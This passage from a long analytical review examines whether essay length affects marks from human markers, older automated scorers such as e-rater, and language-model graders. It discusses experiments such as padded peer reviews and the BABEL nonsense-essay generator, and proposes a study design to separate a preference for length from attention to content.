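Every comparison so far assumes that the students produced their own words. *NIRVANA* (Jelson, Jang and colleagues, 2026) studied 77 American college students who could use ChatGPT as they wrote. The students wrote essays about automation, using an editor that recorded every keystroke, question to ChatGPT and paste. Jelson and colleagues suggested spending about 30 minutes and set no minimum length. The essays averaged 382 words with a standard deviation of 235, so their lengths varied far more than those of SAT essays, even relative to the average.

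Students who asked ChatGPT more questions tended to write longer essays (0.485) and spend more time on the task (0.493). Both figures are rank correlations, which compare students' order on each measure rather than the raw numbers. Jelson and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have helped students past writer's block or led them to elaborate. But students who work longer also have more chances to ask questions, so the correlation doesn't show that asking made the essays longer. Nobody scored the essays for quality, so the study can't show whether the longer ones were better.

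It does show how differently students can arrive at a finished essay. Jelson and colleagues sorted them into four groups:

- 37 wrote nearly all of the final text themselves.
- 15 mixed their own text with ChatGPT's in roughly equal parts.
- 11 did substantial writing or editing of their own but ended up with mostly ChatGPT's text.
- 14 pasted in almost everything, and finished fastest.

The groups differed significantly in the time they took, the questions they asked and how hard their essays were to read. Jelson and colleagues don't report a difference in word count. They could easily have missed one with groups this small, but length doesn't look like a reliable clue to who wrote the words. A student in this study could fill a page with a single paste, whereas filling one in a supervised test takes some skill.

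Access to a chatbot doesn't necessarily make the typical essay longer. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), participants averaged 277 words without AI and 308 with an ordinary chatbot, but the medians were close, at 248 and 254. A few long essays probably account for most of the difference in the averages. Essays that a model wrote alone, from the same instructions, had a median of 496 words and a standard deviation of only 38, compared with 103 for people writing without AI.

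If a whole class had the same model write their essays, the essays would be similar in length, much as they are under a word limit. The differences would mostly reflect the model's defaults and what each student asked for, so a teacher could learn very little from them about how well any student writes. If only some students used a model, a 500-word essay might come from a fast writer or a chatbot, and the teacher couldn't tell which from the word count alone.

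## Whether length itself sways the marker

Researchers have used two methods to test whether markers reward length itself. Some use statistics to hold the writer's ability constant, and others control which texts the markers see. Fleckenstein and colleagues used both methods on essays from the same pool, and the results seem to contradict each other.

### Holding the writer's English constant

The essays came from students of about 17 or 18 at academic secondary schools in Germany and Switzerland. They had 30 minutes to discuss, in English, whether a teacher's ability to relate to students matters more than excellent knowledge of the subject. The 2,389 usable essays averaged 311 words. Professional markers from ETS, the American organisation behind the TOEFL, scored them from 0 to 5.

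Fleckenstein and colleagues had four measures of each student's English: the school grade, the student's rating of their own English writing, a reading test and a listening test. They combined what the four have in common into a single measure of proficiency. Its correlation with essay length was only 0.36, so students with better English tended to write more, but the link was not strong.

Proficiency explained 38% of the differences in essay scores, together with controls for country, gender, general cognitive ability and time of year. When Fleckenstein and colleagues added word count, the figure rose to 62%. With proficiency and the controls held constant, a student who wrote one standard deviation more words scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. In points, that is

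$$0.41 \times \frac{0.72}{81.9} \approx 0.0036 \text{ points per word}$$

or 0.36 points for every extra 100 words, on a scale where most essays scored between 2 and 4.

Those 24 extra percentage points don't prove bias, although they look like evidence of it and Fleckenstein and colleagues lean that way. The ETS markers were looking for good organisation, well-developed ideas and specific examples as well as accurate English. Two students can have the same results on tests of listening and reading, yet one may be quicker to think of an argument and put it in order, write 100 words more in half an hour, and deserve the higher score. That difference would count as an effect of length in the regression, even if the markers never noticed how long the essays were.

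The proficiency measure is also weaker than it sounds, because it reflects the school grade and the student's self-assessment more than the two tests, and none of these four components directly tests writing. Fleckenstein and colleagues suggest adding tests of grammar and vocabulary, or of writing in the student's first language. A first-language essay would be especially useful because it would show which students can build an argument quickly when they don't have to write in English.

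The two ETS markers' agreement of 0.67 implies that about 20% of the variance in their averaged scores is noise. Proficiency and the controls leave 62% of the variance unexplained, so on a rough estimate, about 42% must reflect something that the markers agreed on and the proficiency measure missed. Length accounts for 24 of those 42 percentage points. The markers may have agreed on which essays had better arguments, or they may both have preferred long essays.

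Even if length directly affects marks, the markers might not be making a mistake. Fleckenstein and colleagues say that the markers' training for five-paragraph essays included "a keen appreciation of text length." If so, some markers may have rewarded length because they had learned to. Whether that is bias depends on what the test is meant to measure.

### The same expert score at different lengths

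For the experiment, Fleckenstein and colleagues selected essays from this pool so that length was not linked to quality. They kept only essays that both ETS markers had given the same score of 2, 3 or 4. They then divided these into short (up to 261 words), medium, and long (319 words or more), and picked five essays for each of the nine combinations of score and length.

The markers this time were 84 trainee English teachers at a university in northern Germany, with an average age of 23 and no experience of scoring such essays. Each read nine essays, one from each combination, and scored them with the same guide that the ETS markers had used. The table gives the trainees' average marks, with the number of essays of each kind in the pool in brackets.

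| Experts' score | Short | Medium | Long | Short minus long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.33 (147) | 1.61 (33) | 1.49 (15) | 0.84 |
| 3 | 3.04 (260) | 3.15 (299) | 2.85 (204) | 0.19 |
| 4 | 3.95 (22) | 3.58 (110) | 3.76 (218) | 0.19 |
| All | 3.11 | 2.78 | 2.70 | 0.41 |

The trainees agreed with the experts about which essays were better. But among essays with the same expert score, they marked long ones lower than short ones, the opposite of what Fleckenstein and colleagues had expected. The gap was by far the largest among the weak essays.

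They suggest that many language teachers see writing in a foreign language as a matter of avoiding mistakes. A long weak essay contains more mistakes than a short one, even if it has no more per line. They cite a 1966 experiment in which errors of grammar, spelling and punctuation lowered trainee teachers' marks despite instructions to grade on content alone. The trainees may also have underestimated how hard it is to write 350 words of English in half an hour, since students usually get closer to 90 minutes for an argumentative essay in a German classroom exam.

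### The selection problem

All of this assumes that an expert score of 3 means the same thing for a short essay as for a long one. If the ETS markers rewarded length itself, that assumption is wrong. A long essay with a 3 would have earned part of its score by being long, so an unbiased reader would mark it lower than a short essay with a 3.

Suppose that both groups respond to the true quality of an essay, *Q*, and to its length, *L*. The experts add $b_E$ points for each extra word and the trainees add $b_T$:

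$$E = Q + b_E L \qquad\qquad T = Q + b_T L$$

Nobody can observe *Q*, so the experiment holds *E* constant instead. Substituting one equation into the other gives

$$T = E + (b_T - b_E)\,L$$

The experiment therefore measures only the difference between the experts' bias and the trainees' bias. A negative result could mean that the experts favour long essays and the trainees are neutral, or that the experts are neutral and the trainees dislike long essays. It could also mean that both groups favour long essays, but the trainees less than the experts.

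The numbers fit the first of these possibilities reasonably well. Judging by the cut-offs, the short and long essays probably differed by about 150 words. If the 0.36 points per 100 words from the earlier analysis were entirely expert bias, a neutral reader should have marked the long essays about 0.54 points lower. The trainees marked them 0.41 lower. This is consistent with a large expert bias and no trainee bias, but any other pair of biases with the same difference would also satisfy the equation.

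Noise in the experts' scores makes it harder to argue that neither group was biased. Long essays in the pool averaged 3.5 and short ones averaged 2.7. A score of 2 is further below average for a long essay, so a long essay that got a 2 is more likely than a short one to have been scored too low by chance, and a new reader should tend to give it a higher score. Given the noise estimated above, fair experts and fair trainees should have produced a gap of roughly 0.2 points in favour of the long essays. The actual gap was twice as large and favoured the short essays.

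However, expert bias alone doesn't explain the pattern in the table. A constant bonus per word should produce the same gap at every score, but the trainees' gap was 0.84 points among weak essays and only 0.19 among the others. The theory about mistakes fits this better, because mistakes accumulate faster in weak essays. Chance could also easily produce a gap of 0.19, since each average covers only five essays and essays with the same expert score still differ in quality, but a gap of 0.84 is hard to explain that way.

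Fleckenstein and colleagues recognise that their benchmark may be biased, but consider it implausible that inexperienced trainees judge more fairly than highly trained experts. They conclude that the experts' attention to length is at least partly an appropriate heuristic, and that teachers undervalue length. Their experiment can't confirm this judgement about whom to trust. Expert markers are more practised at applying the scoring guide, but that practice would not remove a preference for length they picked up while learning to apply it.

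### Earlier experiments with teachers

Fleckenstein and colleagues found only two earlier studies of how length affects teachers' overall judgements, one by Osnes and one by Birkel and Birkel (2002). In both, longer texts got better grades. Osnes also found an effect of handwriting. Birkel and Birkel compared long, medium and short texts with many or few spelling mistakes, and found that spelling also affected the grade.

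In the 2002 study described by Behrens and Krelle (2011) in *Schülertexte beurteilen im Licht von Bildungsstandards, Kompetenzrastern und Unterrichtsalltag*, 88 teachers each graded four texts by fourth-graders without a marking scheme. One of the texts received every grade from 1, the best, to 5. Behrens and Krelle list length among the things that make such grading unreliable, along with spelling and grammar mistakes that affect how the teacher judges everything else.

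The study may not have isolated length. Eckes, in *Facetten des Sprachtestens*, describes the four texts as essays "of different quality" (in German) by different pupils. If the long ones were also better, the teachers may have been right to prefer them. To separate length from quality, Birkel and Birkel would have needed a long and a short version of the same text.

The teachers also had a different task. They were grading German writing by primary school children, for whom filling a page may be an achievement. The trainees were grading teenagers' English and may have been looking for mistakes. Both findings could be correct, in which case a marker's response to length depends on what they are looking for. Judges of text written by language models also vary in their response to length, and sometimes prefer the shorter answer.

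### Does experience reduce the effect?

Fleckenstein and colleagues cite two comparisons, from 2010 and 2016, in which experienced markers' scores followed length slightly more closely than novices' scores did.

Training may teach markers to associate length with higher scores. In *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (Attali, 2016), people with little or no experience scored 20 training essays and were told the correct score after each one. The 14 who were accurate enough went on to score other essays. If the correct scores rise with length, trainees will learn from this feedback to expect more from long essays, even if nobody mentions length. An accuracy threshold then removes the people who failed to learn this. The remaining novices are already similar to the experts, which may be why the two groups differed only slightly in their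 use of length.

Khaled Barkaoui made the 2010 comparison, studying essays in English as a second language. A companion paper, *Do ESL Essay Raters' Evaluation Criteria Change With Experience?* (2010), compared 31 experienced markers with 29 novices. Groups of this size can show that experience doesn't remove the link between length and marks, but a slight difference between them is weak evidence that experience strengthens it.

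Experience may not improve marking much in other ways. In *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively* (2025), Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues analysed 6,300 judgements by 315 trainee English teachers in Germany and Switzerland. Trainees who reported more experience of assessing texts tended to be less accurate, while those who spent more time and went back and forth between essays were more accurate. The result may not apply to professionals, but it gives little support to the assumption that practice alone makes a marker fairer.

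Training with a scoring guide might work better. Slides from the International Writing Across the Curriculum Conference's *WAC in High School Settings* (2012) describe a small Ohio study in which 20 school and college English teachers scored the same 42 high-school essays. Among school teachers, length explained 51% of the differences in scores for those not trained in the guide and 36% for those who were. Among college teachers, the figures were 41% and 38%. With 42 essays and so few teachers in each group, even the larger gap may be due to chance. If the training did make a difference, the slides don't show whether trained teachers ignored length or paid more attention to other things.

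Fleckenstein and colleagues mention a more targeted proposal to train markers on essays that vary in length at each score. A marker who has seen a good short essay and a poor long one would have less reason to treat length as a clue to quality. Finding such essays takes some effort, because a training set drawn at random would contain hardly any. In the table above, only 22 of the 429 short essays scored a 4, and only 15 of the 437 long ones scored a 2.

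### Padding the same text

The most direct test so far uses peer reviews, the reports in which researchers assess one another's papers. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2025), in *Peer reviews of peer reviews*, took ten reviews written for NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference, and made a longer version of each, taking care not to add anything useful. They repeated the review's summary in other sections, copied in the reviewed paper's abstract, turned headings into introductory sentences, and wrote out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers as text. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755.

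They then randomly assigned 458 people who had reviewed other papers at the conference to rate one version of one review. On a scale of 1 to 7, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. If one person rated the original and another rated the padded version, the padded one got the higher rating 64% of the time, counting ties as half (95% confidence interval 60% to 69%). Senior reviewers, who oversee the reviewing of many papers, rated the padded reviews 0.39 points higher, compared with 0.58 for ordinary reviewers.

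The padding itself raised the ratings. Differences in writers' skill can't explain the result, because raters were randomly assigned a version and both versions made the same points.

The padding raised ratings for coverage most, by 0.83 points on a five-point scale. It raised constructiveness by 0.37, substantiation (how well the review supports its assessments) by 0.31, and understanding of the paper by 0.25. Some of the gain in coverage might be defensible, since a reader checking that a review contains a proper summary could give credit for a copied abstract. The other gains are harder to defend, because repeating a criticism doesn't support it any better and copying an abstract doesn't require understanding the paper.

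The effect was also modest for such heavy padding. Among SAT essays by different students, an essay only 50 words longer than another would score higher about 63% of the time, according to the earlier estimate. Goldberg and colleagues had to add nearly 490 empty words to produce a similar advantage. Peer reviews and school essays are too different for an exact comparison, and SAT scores are less noisy than single ratings. Still, if essay markers respond to padding as these reviewers did, padding could account for only a small part of the link between length and scores. Most of the link would have to come from the content of the extra words or from differences between the students who write them and those who don't.

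The experiment is a limited guide to essay marking. The raters were volunteers who knew they were taking part in research, and nothing depended on their ratings, so they may have skimmed. A reader who skims is more likely to mistake repetition for thoroughness. The raters also had no detailed scoring guide like those professional essay markers use. A marker who notices the same point three times may well lower the score.

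### Near misses with student essays

Experiments that lengthen or cut the same student essay are hard to find, although some come close. The Ohio slides include an exercise in which audience members scored a paper from a handout. Everyone's paper had the same words, but some copies looked long and others looked short. The presenter concluded that a paper that even looks longer will get a higher grade. The slides don't give the average score for each version, so we can't judge how large the difference was or whether it was more than chance. The design is still a good one, because changing only the layout can't change the quality of the writing.

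Nikmard and Tavassoli (2023), in *The Impact of Test Length on Raters' Mental Processes*, asked 12 learners of English to take three versions of a writing test, an "original" with a minimum of 250 words, a "longer" one with a minimum of 300 and a "shorter" one with a minimum of 200. Each version had a different topic and time limit. Three markers explained their scores aloud, and Nikmard and Tavassoli counted how often the markers mentioned each criterion. The counts hardly differed between versions. For example, the markers made 134 comments about how well the original essays handled the task, 134 about the longer ones and 133 about the shorter ones.

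Nikmard and Tavassoli's comparison of markers' comments doesn't support their conclusion that test designers needn't worry about length influencing scores. A marker could discuss the same criteria in every essay and still judge the longer ones more generously on all of them. Finding out whether this happens would require comparing the markers' scores.

### A design that could settle the matter

Research should start with the test that Kobrin and colleagues proposed, which uses essays that share their examples and differ only in length. But a writer can lengthen an essay either by repeating its points or by explaining the same examples more fully. Markers should ignore repetition but may be right to reward fuller explanation, so an experiment with only two versions would leave the result open to argument.

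Three versions of each essay would help:

- a concise version of about 250 words;
- a padded version of about 350 words, which makes the same points with repetition and filler;
- a developed version, also of about 350 words, which uses the extra space to explain the examples.

If markers score the padded version above the concise one, they are rewarding length itself. If they score the developed version above the padded one, which is equally long, they are responding to content. Both could happen, and comparing the two differences would show how much of the reward for longer essays is bias. If the padded version scores below the concise one, markers are penalising wordiness.

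Researchers can't change the length of an essay that contains mistakes while holding constant both the total number of mistakes and the number per line. Adding correct sentences lowers the number per line, and adding sentences with mistakes raises the total. They would therefore have to run the test twice, holding the total constant once and the number per line constant once. The trainees' harshness towards long weak essays suggests that this difference could matter a great deal, and it is also a reason to include weak, average and strong essays.

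To check that the concise and padded versions of an essay are equally good, independent readers could compare them side by side and list every claim, reason and example in each. The two lists should match. The experiment should not use expert scores for this check, because they may contain the bias under investigation. During scoring, markers should see only one version of any essay, chosen at random, and the test essays should be mixed in with ordinary ones so that nobody knows which they are.

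Such an experiment would be affordable. With the level of agreement between the ETS markers, one marker's score typically strays about 0.45 points from an essay's long-run average. Suppose that about a quarter of the 0.36 points per 100 words were bias, or roughly 0.1 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% level, the number of scores needed for each version is about

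$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.45}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 320$$

Comparing three versions of each essay would take about 960 scores, not many more than the 840 that 20 teachers produced in Ohio. The scores should cover several dozen essays, because padding may help some and spoil others, and this variation would somewhat increase the number of scores needed. Professional markers, classroom teachers and trainees could then score the same essays, which would measure each group's response to length directly, without treating any group as the standard for the others.

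## Length in automated essay scoring

Most essay-scoring programs learn from human marks, as Page's did in the 1960s. If the markers gave longer essays higher scores, for good reasons or bad, a formula fitted to their marks will too. Page openly included length as an input. Later developers tried to exclude its influence, but removing the length variable was not enough.

Most things a program can count increase with essay length. Suppose the number of times a writer uses "because" is related to the score only through length. If that number correlates at 0.7 with word count, and word count correlates at 0.62 with the score, then "because" will correlate with the score at 0.7 × 0.62, or 0.43. A model fitted without the word count will give weight to "because" instead, and a handful of such counts can approximate the word count quite accurately.

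### Leaving length out

ETS has used e-rater to score essays since 1999. Burstein and Chodorow, in *Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers*, explain that the developers ruled out direct measures of length from the beginning. They knew that length correlated strongly with human scores, but they wanted e-rater to evaluate the same things as the markers, whose scoring guides didn't mention length.

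For each essay question, e-rater measured about 52 features in 270 scored essays, and a regression kept the 8 to 12 that best predicted the scores. Five features were kept most often across 75 questions. Two were raw counts that rise with length: the number of words like "would" and "might", and the number of terms that develop an argument, such as "for example" and "because". The third was the share of words like "would" and "might" among all words, which doesn't automatically rise with length. The other two compared the essay's vocabulary with that of essays already scored.

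One of the vocabulary measures also favoured longer essays. The program used cue words and sentence structure to divide an essay into separate arguments, gave each argument a vocabulary score from 1 to 6, and combined the scores like this:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_j a_j + n}{n + 1}$$

Here $a_j$ is the score of argument *j* and *n* is the number of arguments. If the arguments' average score is *m*, the result is higher than *m* whenever *n* is greater than *m*. An essay with two arguments that each score 5 gets a 4, while an essay with eight such arguments gets 5.3, which rounds to 5. Burstein and Chodorow call this effect slight. Eight good points may well deserve a higher score than two, but a program that finds arguments by their cue words can't detect whether one point repeats another.

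On essays from the Test of Written English, taken mostly by people whose first language isn't English, e-rater came within one point of the final human score 92% of the time, but giving every essay a 4 would have done so about 84% of the time. The correlation between e-rater's scores and the human scores was 0.69.

In *Beyond Essay Length*, Chodorow and Burstein (2004) used TOEFL essays to check how much of this success came from length. The 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores beyond what length already predicted. A 2001 version did significantly better and depended less on length, because it relied more on what an essay was about and on how complex and varied its vocabulary was. Even after they controlled for length, the human markers and the 2001 version showed the same pattern of score differences between native speakers of Spanish, Arabic and Japanese.

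Developers excluded length from the 1999 version's inputs, but the program still provided little more information than length would have. The 2001 version improved because it used better information about the essays.

### Version 2

Version 2, which Attali and Burstein described in 2006, had only ten features, and they took great care to make these relatively independent of length. Four of the ten measure mistakes and poor style. A longer essay contains more mistakes simply because it contains more words, so the program uses a rate:

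$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{errors} + 1}{\text{words}}$$

The scoring program adds 1 to the number of errors of each type, divides by the number of words, and takes the logarithm of the result. It adds the 1 because many essays have no errors of a given type, and zero has no logarithm. But this makes the rate depend slightly on length. A flawless 200-word essay has a rate of 1 in 200, twice that of a flawless 400-word essay. This puts short essays with few errors at the greatest disadvantage, because the difference shrinks as errors increase. With one error in every 20 words, the two rates are 5.5% and 5.25%.

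Much more of the effect of length returned through the features called organisation and development. The program labels the parts of an essay as introduction, thesis, main point, supporting idea or conclusion. Organisation compares these parts with a standard five-paragraph essay, and a fourth main point earns nothing extra. Development is the average length of the parts. The number of parts multiplied by their average length is the length of the essay, or at least of everything the program has labelled. A formula that rewards both features therefore rewards length, and once an essay has all the expected parts, longer parts still raise the score.

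These two features generally had the largest weights, together making up at least 30% of the total on average. The program came closest to judging content with two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other answers to the same question, and these made up 15%. Barkaoui and Woodworth cite research on Criterion, ETS's classroom tool based on e-rater, in which content accounted for only 1% to 6% of the variance in scores.

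Attali and Powers (2008), in *A Developmental Writing Scale*, used e-rater's features to trace how writing develops between grades 4 and 12. According to Perelman, they found that the organisation and development features correlated so strongly with the number of words that a word count could replace both. Perelman objects that many rambling, unconnected sentences don't develop an idea. His objection to the labels is fair, because a student whose essay gets a low score for development may learn little more than that it was short. The objection is weaker when applied to the scores, since the human markers in Lee and colleagues' TOEFL study also gave development scores that closely followed length.

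### What agreement with markers can show

Perelman argues more broadly that scoring programs match human marks almost entirely through length. Attali and Burstein accept that a scorer using only length can almost match the agreement between markers, but they write that "such a system is not valid."

One of the eight ASAP essay questions asked eighth-graders for their opinion of computers, and 1,783 answered. The length of these essays predicted each marker's scores slightly better than the other marker's scores did. Kundu and Barbosa (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?*, report that length in tokens correlated with one marker's scores at 0.74 and with the other's at 0.75, while the two markers' scores correlated with each other at 0.72.

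Under the usual theory of test scores, a measure can agree with a human marker better than another human marker does, although Attali and Burstein say this is impossible. Each marker's score contains some chance error, so a comparison of two markers includes error from both. If their scores correlate at *ρ*, a perfect measure of whatever they agree on would correlate with either marker at √*ρ*, which here is about 0.85. Length counts and scoring programs add no chance error of their own, so they can agree with a marker better than a second marker does, even if they miss much of what both markers see. *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2000) describes an evaluation of Page's method on essays by trainee teachers, where the program's scores typically correlated with a marker's at 0.72 and two markers' scores correlated at only 0.65.

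Attali and Burstein therefore proposed a different test. Almost 2,000 pupils in grades 6 to 12 had each written two essays on different questions, and a score that reflects writing ability should be similar for both. E-rater's scores for the two essays correlated at 0.59, compared with 0.58 for the average of two human markers. They then estimated how closely the program and the markers would agree if neither made chance errors:

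$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{eh}}{\sqrt{r_{ee}\, r_{hh}}}$$

Here $r_{eh}$ is the correlation between e-rater's score on one essay and the human score on the other, and $r_{ee}$ and $r_{hh}$ are the correlations between each method's own scores on the two essays. The result was 0.97, which Attali and Burstein take as evidence that the two methods measure almost the same thing.

The result shows that e-rater is consistent, but it doesn't answer the objection about length. Pupils who write a lot on one question probably write a lot on the next, so a length-only scorer would be consistent too, and might also reach a high figure by this formula. Running one through the same analysis would test this. Two methods can rank students almost identically even when they measure very different things. Attali and Burstein mention a 1979 study in which a multiple-choice test of English, which involved no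 writing, reached 0.90 by this method.

Evidence from outside the test is more informative and less favorable to e-rater. Powers and colleagues studied about 900 prospective graduate students who had each written two GRE essays and supplied coursework, grades and ratings of their own writing. The table shows how strongly the essay scores correlated with some of this evidence.

| Other evidence of writing skill | One marker | Two markers | e-rater | One marker and e-rater |
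|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework, scored by trained readers | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Grades in courses with a lot of writing | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Students' comparison of themselves with peers | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Reported success with various kinds of writing | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.23 |

All the correlations are low, partly because the outside measures are unreliable, but e-rater's are lower than even a single marker's. For coursework, adding a second marker raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.38, while adding e-rater raised it only to 0.33. Powers and colleagues suggest that some of the gap arises because e-rater rarely gives very high or very low scores. They also warn that a program and a marker could agree because both respond to something irrelevant, and give length as a possible example in early systems. They note that e-rater didn't use length as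 a feature, but Chodorow and Burstein later found that a version from around the same time added little beyond length.

If markers are wrong to reward length, a program that imitates them will reproduce the error. ETS acknowledges that researchers have published little on how markers think when they score essays, and that this could undermine confidence in computer scores designed to emulate human ones.

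### Attempts to fool e-rater

A more direct way to test what a program rewards is to write essays that have only the rewarded features. For *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001), students and teachers wrote essays meant to get a higher or lower score from the e-rater program than they deserved. According to a summary by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, two human readers' scores were within a point of each other 92% of the time, but e-rater's scores were within a point of the readers' only 65% of the time. An essay made of repeated paragraphs got a 6 from e-rater, the top score.

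ETS responded by making newer versions of e-rater flag essays with this kind of repetition and send them to human markers without a computer score, according to *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later summary of the same research. The flag catches the crudest padding but doesn't change the scoring formula. An essay that makes the same point three times in different words would probably not be flagged.

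*The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) describes a program that Perelman and three undergraduates built over four weekly meetings in 2014. The program turns one to three keywords into an essay of grammatical-looking nonsense, full of long and rare words. One essay begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to ETS's online practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 scored 6.

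He stresses length because 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit of 1,000. He had made essays that long by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays generated from the same keywords. But if most of the other 22 essays were also close to 1,000 words, length can't explain why some scored 6 and others 4. Submitting each original 500-word essay alongside its doubled version would have shown whether length raised the score, since the doubled version makes no more sense than the original. The experiment does show that an essay could get a top score from e-rater without meaning anything.

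ETS researchers later developed a flag for nonsense essays like these, but Perelman points out that the underlying scores are still fairly high. The newer version of e-rater gave the essays a mixture of 3s and 4s on the two sets of questions that resemble the GRE's. Those scores are lower than the ones he got in 2014. He thinks doubling the length of the essays would have raised them, though nobody seems to have tried it.

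Students can't take an essay generator into an exam, as Perelman acknowledges, but they can learn to write longer essays, use rarer words and memorise stock phrases. A program can also score good writing too low. Perelman cites a report by Mark Shermis, a supporter of automated scoring, who ran Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through several early systems. At 271 words, it got only 2s and 3s.

### Neural scorers

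Newer scoring programs use neural networks, which learn their own features from the text, so developers can't exclude length by leaving it off a list of inputs. A network that processes an essay word by word can easily detect how many words it contains, and can use that count in scoring if length predicts the marks in its training data.

Jeon and Strube (2021), in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring*, argue that the best neural scorers at the time might be benefiting from essay length. They found that a very simple neural model matched the best published results on a standard collection of essays, which suggests that doing well on it didn't require a sophisticated understanding of writing. They then built a model meant to consider an essay's content without its length, by comparing it with that of essays that received each possible score. The model performed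 about as well as the best existing systems on both the standard collection and a second one.

That success has two possible explanations. An essay's content may carry most of the information that its length does, because students who write more also cover more of the topic. A scorer could then ignore length and lose little accuracy, and markers who respond to length would mostly be responding to how much of the topic an essay covers. Alternatively, similarity to high-scoring essays may itself be an indirect measure of length. High-scoring essays tend to be long and so mention many things, and a short essay can't resemble them closely however good it is. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to see how the model scores essays of equal length, or how its score changes when someone pads an essay.

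### Language models as markers

A general-purpose language model can score an essay without any training on marked examples. It takes the question, the essay and usually the scoring guide as input, and outputs a score. Because nobody has fitted it to a particular group of markers' scores, it can't directly copy how those markers respond to length, though it may have learned a similar response from its training.

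Kundu and Barbosa tested two models that are now old, GPT-3.5 (then the model behind ChatGPT) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2. They used the ASAP question about computers and another that asked seventh-graders for a story about patience. The table gives the correlation between each scorer's scores and the number of tokens in the essay.

| Scorer | Essays about computers | Stories about patience |
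|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 0.74 and 0.75 | 0.62 and 0.63 |
| Llama-2 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

GPT-3.5's scores were almost unrelated to essay length, and Kundu and Barbosa say that, unlike the human markers, it was not lenient towards longer essays. But random scores would also show no length bias, and GPT-3.5's scores were only weakly related to the human ones. The correlation was about 0.2 on both questions, and on the essays about computers GPT-3.5 averaged 1.9 out of 6, while the markers averaged 4.3.

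Llama-2's scores correlated much more strongly with the first marker's on the essays about computers (0.59), but length accounted for most of this agreement. The next table shows partial correlations calculated from the published figures.

| Pair of scorers | Correlation | With length held constant |
|---|---|---|
| The two human markers | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2 and the first marker | 0.59 | 0.20 |
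| GPT-3.5 and the first marker | 0.23 | 0.12 |

After controlling for length, Llama-2 and the marker agreed only slightly about which essays were better. Controlling for length also halved the correlation between the two human markers, so much of their agreement also reflected length or qualities that go with it, such as the number of reasons an essay gives.

Kundu and Barbosa found that human markers tended to give higher scores to longer essays with more linking words, regardless of spelling and grammar. Both models, by contrast, detected mistakes reliably and seem to have factored them into their scores. That could weaken the link between a model's scores and essay length, just as attention to mistakes may have led the German trainee teachers to mark long essays down.

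### Less swayed by length, or just less accurate?

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, ran a larger comparison using models with downloadable weights. One of their collections, ASAP 2.0, contains 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 10, each based on a source text and scored from 1 to 6. The best model, Llama-3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.60 with the human scores when it received the full scoring guide, and its scores were on average only 0.05 points too low.

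On ASAP 2.0, word count correlated at 0.71 with human scores and at 0.47 with the model's scores. Kucia and colleagues infer that wordiness affects the model's scores less than it affects human scores, and that the model's scores seem to follow the scoring guide's content criteria more closely.

The lower correlation doesn't justify this conclusion, because disagreement alone would produce it. The published kappa, average error and spread of scores imply that the model's scores correlated with the human ones at about 0.60. Suppose that the model had copied the human scores, including any bias towards length, and then added random error until the correlation fell to 0.60. Its correlation with length would have been

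$$0.60 \times 0.71 \approx 0.43$$

which is slightly lower than the 0.47 that Kucia and colleagues found. Relative to its agreement with people, the model's scores followed length about as closely as one would expect from a noisy copy of a human marker.

In the same figures, Llama-3.1's scores still correlate with the human scores at about 0.44 when length is held constant, compared with 0.20 for Llama-2 in the earlier study. The two studies used different essays and markers, so the comparison is rough, but the agreement between Llama-3.1's scores and the human scores seems to reflect much more than length.

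Kucia and colleagues also tested DREsS and ELLIPSE, two collections of essays by learners of English in which markers scored separate traits. In DREsS, length correlated about equally with the human scores (0.37) and the model's (0.39). In ELLIPSE, it correlated at 0.18 with the human scores and 0.33 with the model's. Random error can only weaken a correlation, so it can't explain why the model's was higher on ELLIPSE. The model's scores on ELLIPSE must have depended more than the markers' did on length or something correlated with it.

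They conclude that the models' systematic errors come mainly from strictness rather than from relying on length. This is clearly true of grammar. When the prompt listed only the trait names, Llama-3.1 scored grammar in the ELLIPSE essays an average of 1.04 points too low on a scale from 1 to 5. Its typical error, ignoring direction, was 1.06 points, so nearly all of the error was strictness. A teacher could remove most of it by adding a point to every score, and Kucia and colleagues found that a handful of human-scored essays is often enough to detect such an offset.

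Strictness explains much less about the overall scores on ASAP 2.0. With the full scoring guide, the model's average score was almost exactly right, but its typical error was 0.60 points and it gave the same score as the markers for only 47% of essays. Adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't help, because the model scored some essays too high and others too low.

### Small models against a word count

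A school that can't send pupils' work to an outside company might want a model small enough to run on its own computer. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested four such models, of between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, on 1,199 essays from all eight ASAP questions. They asked each model either for one overall score or for separate trait scores, which they combined.

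They also included a length-only baseline. For each question, the shortest essay gets the lowest possible score, the longest gets the highest, and the rest fall in between in proportion to their length:

$$\text{score} = \text{lowest} + (\text{highest} - \text{lowest}) \times \frac{w - w_{\min}}{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}$$

If essays run from 20 to 320 words and scores from 0 to 3, scaling length linearly gives a 120-word essay a 1. This formula is not fitted to human scores, and shuffling the words of every essay would not change its results.

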